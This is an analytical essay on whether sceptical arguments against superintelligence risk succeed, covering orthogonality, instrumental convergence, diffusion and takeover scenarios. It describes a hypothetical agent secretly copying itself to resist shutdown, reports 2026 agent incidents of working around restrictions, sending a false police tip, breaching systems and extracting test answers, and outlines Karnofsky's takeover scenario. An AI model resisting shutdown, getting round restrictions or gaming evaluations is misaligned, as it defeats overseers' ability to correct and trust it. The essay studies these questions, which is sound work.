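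A missing skill can still matter a great deal. Suppose a plan has five steps that each depend on a different skill. A system with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step completes the plan 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. A system with a 99.9% chance at four of the steps but only a 20% chance at the fifth completes it about 20% of the time, although most people would call the second system more impressive.

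Sceptics have a good objection if they can name a skill that every dangerous plan needs and explain why AI will continue to lack it. This is hard to do, because the system might choose a different plan, pay a person to do the difficult step or use another program for it. Several gaps in AI's abilities that were supposed to last have also closed within a year or two.

Superintelligence is not meaningless or impossible just because intelligence has many parts. A machine can be better than people at each part, and it can be dangerous without being better at all of them. Brock (2026) makes a sounder objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He recalls the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that "Intelligence is what the tests test", and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts what a machine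 will be able to do by extending a line from mice through Einstein to AI. A model's success at mathematics is not enough to show that it can run or deceive a company, so people who expect either need evidence about those particular skills.

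## Why would a more capable machine act against people?

The main argument for worrying about superintelligence starts from the claim that people could be in the way of a machine's ordinary goal. Many sceptics point out that a system that can deceive or run a company might never have a reason to use those skills against anyone, and they think that people who fear superintelligence have simply assumed the reason. Some accuse them of giving machines the motives of ambitious men. Others expect a truly intelligent machine to be kind, or say that a machine clever enough to destroy the world couldn't be foolish enough to misread its instructions. There is some truth in all these objections, but the main argument doesn't depend on the machine being ambitious, cruel or stupid.

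### Human motives in machines

Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he traced the fear to "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". Natural selection is competitive, so human intelligence comes with a drive to dominate rivals and collect resources. An engineered system has no such history, and intelligence alone doesn't give it goals.

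The investor Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, makes a similar argument about emotions. He argues that evolution gave people fear and anger because a brain is too slow to calculate every danger, and he sees no reason for anyone to build such emotions into a computer. He also cites the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI system without feelings can't want anything.

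Sceptics are right that a machine wouldn't inherit a primate's instincts. But a system can have a goal in a more limited sense if it chooses actions according to how likely they are to bring about some result. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, protects its queen because it is more likely to win with a queen than without one. It doesn't need to fear losing the queen, and it gives her up when a sacrifice improves its position.

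Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answers Shermer by comparing people to ants. Builders who have nothing against ants still destroy their colonies when putting up houses, because the ants are in the way and the builders are far more powerful. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the AI system similarly kills people because they are "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels. That scenario may be wildly implausible, but it doesn't assume that the AI has an alpha male's drive to dominate.

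Andreessen and Shermer therefore misread the argument when they reply that machines lack life or feelings. Pinker's objection is odder, because the people he criticises also rely on his distinction between intelligence and motivation.

### Would a truly intelligent machine be kind?

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve things. Pinker makes nearly the same claim when he writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He finds this reassuring because intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but it doesn't bring kindness either, which is why Bostrom finds it alarming.

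*Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates the idea with aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and a machine that valued paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. The example shows that a silly goal doesn't make planning harder. It is weaker evidence that a highly intelligent mind could value paperclips and nothing else, because the people in it still care about everything they did before.

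Chorost, whom Shermer quotes with approval, thinks intelligence would bring morality with it. By the time an AI system could imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, he writes, it would "know that it would be morally wrong to do so". Shermer adds Peter Singer's image of an escalator of reason, which carries people from reasoning about their own interests to taking other people's into account. In a more philosophical version of the argument, a machine able to discover the truths of mathematics, which nobody can see or touch, should be able to discover moral truths as well.

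If all of that is correct, the machine would know what is right, but it might not act on that knowledge. People often do things they believe to be wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely accept a moral truth and be entirely unmoved by it, and anyone who thinks this is impossible has a serious reason to reject the orthogonality thesis. Relying heavily on that view would still be reckless, because a machine might be a superb planner and lack whatever makes moral truths persuasive to people.

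Chorost also argues, more practically, that an AI system would have to trade and bargain in an economy run by people, who would punish it for behaving badly. This is a good reason to expect decent behaviour from a system that people can punish. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that society controls particularly evil people this way most of the time, but she thinks it would probably work less well on more capable creatures.

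Some worried writers forget that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Companies don't choose goals at random, and they train their models hard to be helpful, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to have a terrible goal needs a further argument. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) claim separately that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods.

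### The museum and the off switch

A harmless goal can still give a system reasons to do harmful things. *Instrumental convergence* defines the term as the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. Bostrom's list of such strategies includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Survival, intelligence and resources make nearly any goal easier to achieve.

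Suppose a museum asks an AI agent to finish cataloguing its archive by the end of the year, and the agent always chooses the action that makes a finished catalogue most likely. In October the staff decide to switch it off because it costs too much. If it lets them, the staff will take over and have a 30% chance of finishing on time. If it keeps running, the chance is 80%. It could try to avoid shutdown, perhaps by secretly copying itself to another computer, but if the staff caught it, they would stop trusting its entries and recheck them, which would lower the chance to 20%.

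| What the agent does | Chance of a finished catalogue |
|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown | 30% |
| Resists, with a 10% chance of success | 26% |
| Resists, with a 50% chance of success | 50% |
| Resists, with a 90% chance of success | 74% |

The agent resists shutdown if its chance of success is above about 17%, and otherwise accepts it. Its goal is the same in both cases. The calculation only has to include the fact that the agent can't finish the catalogue while it is switched off, and doesn't depend on pride, anger or a will to live. Shermer, describing the superintelligence that the film-maker James Barrat fears, links its reluctance to be switched off to self-awareness, which makes the argument sound more mysterious than it is.

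The museum's developers could change the result by making the agent also care about obedience. Resistance never improves the chance of finishing by more than 50 percentage points, so an agent that valued obedience more than a 50-point gain would always accept shutdown. It is hard to train a system that reliably weighs obedience against finishing in this way, including in situations its developers never thought of.

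Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, but other considerations can outweigh it. Money helps with almost anything a person might want, yet few people rob banks, because they think it's wrong or expect to get caught.

### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Pinker also argues that the usual disaster stories refute themselves. In one, an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a system told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker says such stories require an AI system "so brilliant that it could figure out how to transmute elements" yet so imbecilic that it makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. They also require, he says, designers who would give it control of the universe without testing it. Shermer repeats the argument in *Skeptic*, and in September 2026 Pinker still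 called most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the one about paperclips.

He was right that machines would get better at interpreting instructions as their other abilities improved. Today's language models usually understand that someone who wants a steady water level doesn't want a town flooded. Writers who still present a machine that takes instructions too literally as the main danger are out of date. Torres, for instance, thought that people would have to load the right values into a machine, and that 90% of them might not be enough, just as a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right person.

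Grace gives a good reason to doubt the comparison. Someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out something essential, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. But systems that learn from many photographs almost never produce faces without noses. If AI systems also learn values from examples, their errors may be small, and small errors may be tolerable, since people's values already differ.

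Understanding what someone meant is different from caring about it, as Krakovna pointed out in 2015. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, and may need to know it to find the loophole. During one of METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code, and it could very probably have explained that the testers didn't want this.

Developers can reward a model for what it does, but they can't directly see why it does it. A model that tries to help its users and one that tries to get high scores will behave alike as long as helpful answers score highest. The difference becomes visible only when a model can score well in some other way. A score-seeking model that did so would be succeeding by its own standard, so the objection that a brilliant machine couldn't be so stupid misreads the argument.

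Pinker's point about testing is more substantial, because it is about how careful people are. He notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Engineers and governments studied the accidents and changed the designs. Testing works well on a machine that makes mistakes, but less well on something like the museum's agent, which would pass any test in which it expected resistance to fail.

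### Grace's loosely goal-directed machines

Many sceptics understand all this and still disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check a sample. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the present state of the technology and consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests don't represent experts as a whole, but the best critics of instrumental convergence also dispute its premises.

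Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks the word "goal-directed" covers very different machines. At one extreme is an agent that always does whatever best serves a single goal, which gives it a reason to control anything that might help. For example, an agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube could compromise on red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

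No real system can always find the best possible action, because that takes too much computation. Grace calls real systems pseudo-agents and imagines a range of them, starting with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system at the far end would keep a room at 68°F by buying up research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She thinks many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. A household robot might keep the house tidy by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, without ever looking for a strange new way to do it.

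According to a standard argument, such systems would become more consistent over time. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, treats bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it has a pear, a trader could offer it an orange, then a banana, then an apple, then the original pear, charging a penny for every swap it considers an improvement. The system would end up with the same pear and three pennies fewer, so it has an incentive to make its preferences consistent. Grace defended a version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but in 2022 she added that the repair may not work. If the system decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still form a circle and it can still lose money.

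She also doubts that customers would pay for extreme agents. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. If single-minded agents tend to cause damage, buyers will want something milder. She concedes that the market would probably produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on people other than the buyer.

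Her argument doesn't need AI systems to have exactly human values. Carlsmith (2025) defends a related view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that systems with very alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

An agent's reasons to seek power also depend on how far ahead its goals extend. A chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't use that time to raise money for better coaching, and an agent that cares only about the next few minutes has equally little use for power. This is reassuring about a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but less so about agents on assignments that last for weeks. Grace's objection succeeds against anyone who treats every useful AI system as a single-minded maximiser. It doesn't settle how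 far developers will move towards that extreme as they build agents for longer and harder projects, and she acknowledges that nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

### Gallow on random desires

Bostrom argued in 2014 that instrumental convergence gives reason to think "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University, asks how much of this would follow even if a machine were perfectly rational. Gallow tests the argument with decision theory, the study of rational choice, by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires.

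He finds that rationality alone makes the agent more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. He doesn't find a similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as resource acquisition and self-improvement. He concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, at best.

A simple case shows how the preference for options arises. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a free choice among three different outcomes. An agent that ranks all four at random will prefer the second door three times out of four. Shutdown is rather like the first door, because an agent that is switched off makes no more choices. But other people or machines may still bring about what the agent wanted after it is shut down. Even a strong preference for staying on is also far from a plan to take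 over the world.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one of the leanings that Gallow accepts, arguing that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what its goal requires. This seems to overlook planning. A father saving for his daughter's education would refuse a drug that made him care only about gambling, because he can foresee what would happen to the money. Even if rationality doesn't strictly require him to refuse, a machine that plans ahead might well refuse a change to its own goals for the same reason.

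Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much these theorems reveal about whether AI may soon threaten humanity. Training doesn't choose goals at random, which is a difficulty for both the theorems and Gallow's analysis. Training could make a system safer than one with random goals by teaching it to accept correction, or more dangerous if developers mostly reward it for finishing long projects in which money, computers and access are useful. Gallow's result is therefore a good answer to the claim that catastrophe follows from rationality alone, but we can't use it to predict what trained systems will do.

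### Is the idea too vague to test?

Arepo (2026) makes a broader attack in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in October, arguing that people have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and that no better definition is likely to fix it. Even on the most favourable reading, Arepo finds it a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Arepo also distrusts it because sweeping predictions made before any evidence was available have usually failed. The author, who claims no expertise, had spent roughly 200 to 300 hours studying recent technical work on AI safety.

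The complaint about vagueness is fair. "A wide range of goals" could mean nearly all goals or just many. If an agent grabs resources, supporters can count this as a success for the theory, and if it doesn't, they can say it wasn't capable enough yet. Andreessen made a similar complaint in 2023 when he asked "What is the testable hypothesis?", which is a much better argument than his comparison with a toaster.

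"Incoherent" goes too far, though. The museum example makes it clear why staying on would help, and it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. Agents with long-term goals should resist correction more often as their chances of success improve, unless something in their training outweighs the incentive. Nobody has shown how closely real systems resemble the museum's agent. Armchair predictions also have a poor record, which is a reason for modesty on both sides, since Andreessen's confidence that AI will never have goals rests on one too.

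Arepo worries that the idea does harm by drawing effort away from better causes and encouraging a warlike attitude between nations. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the idea is correct.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The AI agents of 2026 provide some evidence. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including on sites belonging to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. In a more notorious incident over the summer, OpenAI's agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

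In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses another case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman considers the danger real but mundane, and thinks the companies make it worse by fixating on a future "machine god". Jerry Kaplan is also unconvinced by predictions of doom, as he tells Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

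These incidents count against the view that a program can't act against people's wishes because it isn't alive. Claude isn't alive in any ordinary sense and showed no sign of ill will, yet it got round restrictions. But the incidents are weak evidence for the ambitious version of instrumental convergence, because getting round an obstacle to finish a task is very different from gathering power or fighting to stay switched on. A simpler explanation is that developers reward models for completing tasks, so the models have learned to persist when they should stop. One of Grace's loosely goal-directed systems could behave this way. Arepo criticises people who used instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face attack, and an agent can indeed break rules to finish its work without having any larger plan.

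A system acting out of bad habit can do the same damage on a given day as one following a plan, but developers can hope to train the habit away once they notice it. A system with a plan might respond to the same training by becoming more careful about when it breaks the rules.

Most of the time, current models do roughly what people ask. Companies would hardly pay so much for agents that regularly turned on them. Google reported in October that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This record is evidence against the view that today's training methods routinely produce hostile machines. It is weaker evidence about systems that would have a good chance of getting away with resistance, because the museum's agent also behaves perfectly well until it has that chance.

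Anthropic responded to its findings by suspending live internet access for all internal evaluations. Pinker has this kind of correction in mind when he says that societies learn to make technology safe. But the false tip took two months to come to light, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". The delay did little harm in that case because the model had no use for the extra time.

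## How much power would superior intelligence give?

A machine that resisted people would be dangerous only if it could succeed, and many sceptics doubt that it could, however clever it was. They point out that power also depends on money, machinery, legal authority and people's cooperation, and that a new superintelligence might start with very little of these. This is probably the sceptics' best argument, because it doesn't require AI progress to stop or dispute the test scores that AI companies publish.

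### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", although both transformed the world. They expect AI's largest effects on society to take decades, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

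Their reason is that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, creating a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion.

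Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but a law firm still has to learn when to trust it, change how its staff work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

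AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as which defendants will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even successful medical AI doesn't necessarily replace doctors. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, yet employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them.

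Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely known. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

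### Which organisations have to adopt AI?

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest users determine the speed of adoption, not the most careful ones. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys covered different things, so both figures could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on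 any given day.

The AI Futures Project makes the better objection that AI could become powerful without most organisations adopting it. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own newest models, and in 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Those contracts don't show that the military has given AI much authority, but if it did, slow change in hospitals would offer no protection.

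Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual economic change but a poor reason to feel safe, because criminals don't have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to adopt AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal, and agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. In their reply, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on making society more resilient.

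### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who worry about superintelligence measure intelligence when they should measure power, which the two define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their ancestors 20,000 years ago, but they can fly across oceans and cure infections because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

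*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from May 2026, objects that human-AI teams keep up with AI alone only because of how the comparison is set up. Every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team, so the team can never fall behind, even if the human contributes nothing, as eventually happened in chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but think few important tasks benefit so much from fast calculation. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, where chance limits accuracy, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

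These predictions are useful because they could be proved wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, puts language models about 20% behind superforecasters and expects them to catch up by mid-2027. Catching up wouldn't refute the prediction about forecasting, but a clear lead over teams of trained forecasters would. The essay also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than human debaters. That is a real achievement, but people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so it doesn't show that AI could persuade them to act against their own interests.

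Even if humans and AI always perform best as a team, the human may not be in charge of it. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe AI that chief executives could rely on for most or all of their big decisions. A chief executive could still refuse the AI's advice, but if refusing nearly always lost money, the board would soon want someone who refused less often.

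Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. Companies can audit AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and give each one only the access it needs. As AI takes over other work, supervising it will become a growing part of people's jobs. The pair think none of this requires a scientific breakthrough.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods should work on AI of roughly human ability, but it compares using them against a superintelligence to relying on a secure web connection for protection from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Mossad, however, has money, agents and a state behind it. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence could acquire anything similar.

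### Knowledge needs experiments

To build a weapon or a business empire, a machine would have to learn things that nobody yet knows. Pinker argues that it could learn them only by observation and experiment. As in Luuk's simulation, a cleverer experimenter can't make a slow test finish sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely put thousands of bad drivers on the road to learn from their crashes. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan discusses this kind of limit with Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for data from the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

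Intelligence can still greatly reduce the number of experiments, or the time they take. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated, and a test can detect the contamination even in a mixture. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the samples shows which half contains the contaminated one, and repeated halving finds it in ten tests. An even cleverer scientist could number the samples in binary and run all ten tests at once, using each to determine one digit of the contaminated sample's number. This would cut the wait from about 500 tests to the length of one, but the scientist would still have to run the tests.

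Nobody knows how much of science is like this. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so self-driving cars may have progressed slowly because they learn inefficiently. Teenagers have already spent years learning how objects and people move, so the comparison somewhat overstates how quickly they learn to drive. But it does show that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars were not a fixed minimum.

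Pinker's argument is most convincing for slow processes, such as ageing or the effects of an economic policy, and much less so for hacking, where a program can try an attack and see the result in seconds. A superintelligence that gained power would probably do so first through computers, and might then use that access to pay for slower experiments.

### Diminishing returns

Pinker's exchange with Richard Hanania grew out of an article in which Hanania discussed diminishing returns to intelligence, where each further increase in intelligence achieves less than the one before. Weather forecasting shows how this can happen. If small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, making the initial measurements ten times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement would add another 6.6 days.

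Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, accepted in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb, that minds are physical and that human intelligence may be far below the maximum, but he doubted that a brilliant mind can get whatever it wants. He said Stephen Hawking would have had great trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Einstein, though stronger, would have failed too. He also cited Australia's use of soldiers with machine guns in 1932 to kill emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered and most survived. Another of his examples was a brilliant roommate who spent his time playing World of Warcraft.

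These examples are good arguments against treating intelligence as a magic power, but weaker ones against the idea that a clever system could become powerful in ordinary ways. Hawking could have asked someone else to put the cat in the carrier, and an AI system with an email account and some money could get help too. The emus won a battle, but people still decide how much of Australia is farmland. The roommate apparently didn't want power, so we can learn little from him about someone who does.

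Small advantages can also add up when they are used many times. A trader who is right about 51% of even bets has only about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, but about a 98% chance after 10,000. This assumes that the bets are independent and nobody notices and stops betting against the trader. An AI system that was only slightly better than a person at each attempt could likewise build up a large advantage, because speed and copying would give it far more attempts.

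### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky takes this reasoning much further in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He asks whether AI systems would win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might. He thinks they could, even if each were no more capable than a skilled human, because there could be so many of them.

His calculation uses a report by Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and the finished system performs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years. A company could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year each. Cold Takes compares several hundred million copies with 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the American armed forces.

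Estimates based on current figures are much lower. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Producing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one. If a company trained a model on 50 trillion tokens, the same computing power could therefore produce about 150 trillion. A copy of the model that wrote 50 tokens a second, day and night, would produce about 1.6 billion a year.

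Prices allow another estimate. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built a simple operating system using 2.6 billion tokens, for $916.92. That is about 35 cents per million tokens, so $1 billion would buy about 2.8 quadrillion tokens.

| Basis of the estimate | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's calculation for a future human-level system | About 320 million |
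| $1 billion at the price of Google's project | About 1.8 million |
| Computing power used to train on 50 trillion tokens | About 95,000 |

Both current estimates are rough. Leading companies don't publish how much text they train on, and reinforcement learning uses extra computing power that could run more copies. Google's price also comes from one project that used one fairly cheap model.

A copy isn't equivalent to a human worker either. Kapoor and Narayanan note that simple operating systems are common undergraduate projects. A person who thought aloud at 200 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 108 years to get through the agents' 2.6 billion tokens. The agents probably used many of those tokens to reread their own work.

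The computing power behind one of today's models could run a workforce the size of a large company or army, working around the clock, but too small to be a rival population. If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year and each copy doesn't need more of it to run, the number of copies would reach 320 million in about four to six years. More capable models may well need more computing power per copy, which would delay this.

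Large numbers of AI copies would not be enough by themselves. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers, or that most industries could make good use of them. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers, and recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them. He also argues that competition between AI companies wouldn't protect people if the AI systems cooperated against them. Such cooperation is a big assumption, because systems with different goals might find it more useful to report each other.

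Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave another reason for doubt in *Noema* in 2023. AI needs people to mine metals, make chips, build power stations and lay cables, so a superintelligence would presumably try to keep humanity alive. Replacing all those workers would take a long time, and people could notice and intervene at each step.

This is a strong argument against sudden extinction, but a weaker one that people would stay in control, because rulers have always depended on farmers without letting them rule. Richards and colleagues also consider whether an AI system could manipulate people into doing the physical work. They suggest teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies teach staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That would help, but not against an AI system that paid good wages for work that seemed harmless.

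### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The effects were very large at the start of the production process and much smaller at the end:

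| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value that low means they can hardly replace each other.

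The formula behind this estimate shows how severe the limit can be. For a single stage in which AI's output A and human effort H matter equally, and both start at 1, it gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Most of the possible benefit comes from the first doubling, and after that only more human effort would help much.

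The study also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. They also couldn't measure quality directly, and they left out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so some of the apparent effect could come from developers who were about to get busier anyway.

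Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can reasonably cite this study as evidence that a huge improvement at one task may have only a modest effect on the final result. But it is weak evidence about superintelligence. The bottleneck exists because people still review the code, and a more capable system might review it as well as they do. H would then no longer be human effort, and the formula would no longer describe the process. The limit at the end of the process, people's time to try new apps, would be harder for AI to remove. But that limit wouldn't apply to a system trying to break into computers, because it wouldn't need customers.

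### Williams on speed and direction

Williams defends "responsible AI scepticism" in the same November essay in which he praises the forecasters he calls crazy. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is progressing rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Williams is broadly sympathetic to this position and counts Pinker and Narayanan among those who hold it.

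He divides the opposing view into three claims, each of which combines a direction with a speed and scale:

| Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|
| AI will do more of the work of improving AI | It will do most of that work within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically |
| AI will surpass people at more tasks | It will quickly become far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task |
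| AI will transform the world | It may compress a century of technological progress into a decade |

Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments count only against the right-hand column. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, have more uneven abilities and change the world more gradually than its most excited observers expect. He also starts out doubtful because extraordinary events are rare and claims about them need extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no argument that rules out the faster version, so he thinks sceptics have to take it into account when societies make decisions.

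Most of the arguments about diffusion, experiments and bottlenecks concern how fast AI will advance. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will keep control is also about where AI is heading. They support it with sensible methods for supervising AI, but those methods have not yet been tested on a system much more capable than its supervisors. They also decline to predict what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it is today, comparing the attempt to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution trying to foresee electricity.

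That modesty is reasonable, but it means their forecast covers only part of the period that worries other people. The AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison that they mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, though they have never given a number. If the gap is that long, governments will have much more time to learn how to supervise advanced AI, and many people alive today will live to see whether they succeed.

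## Should attention and rules centre on general systems or on present uses?

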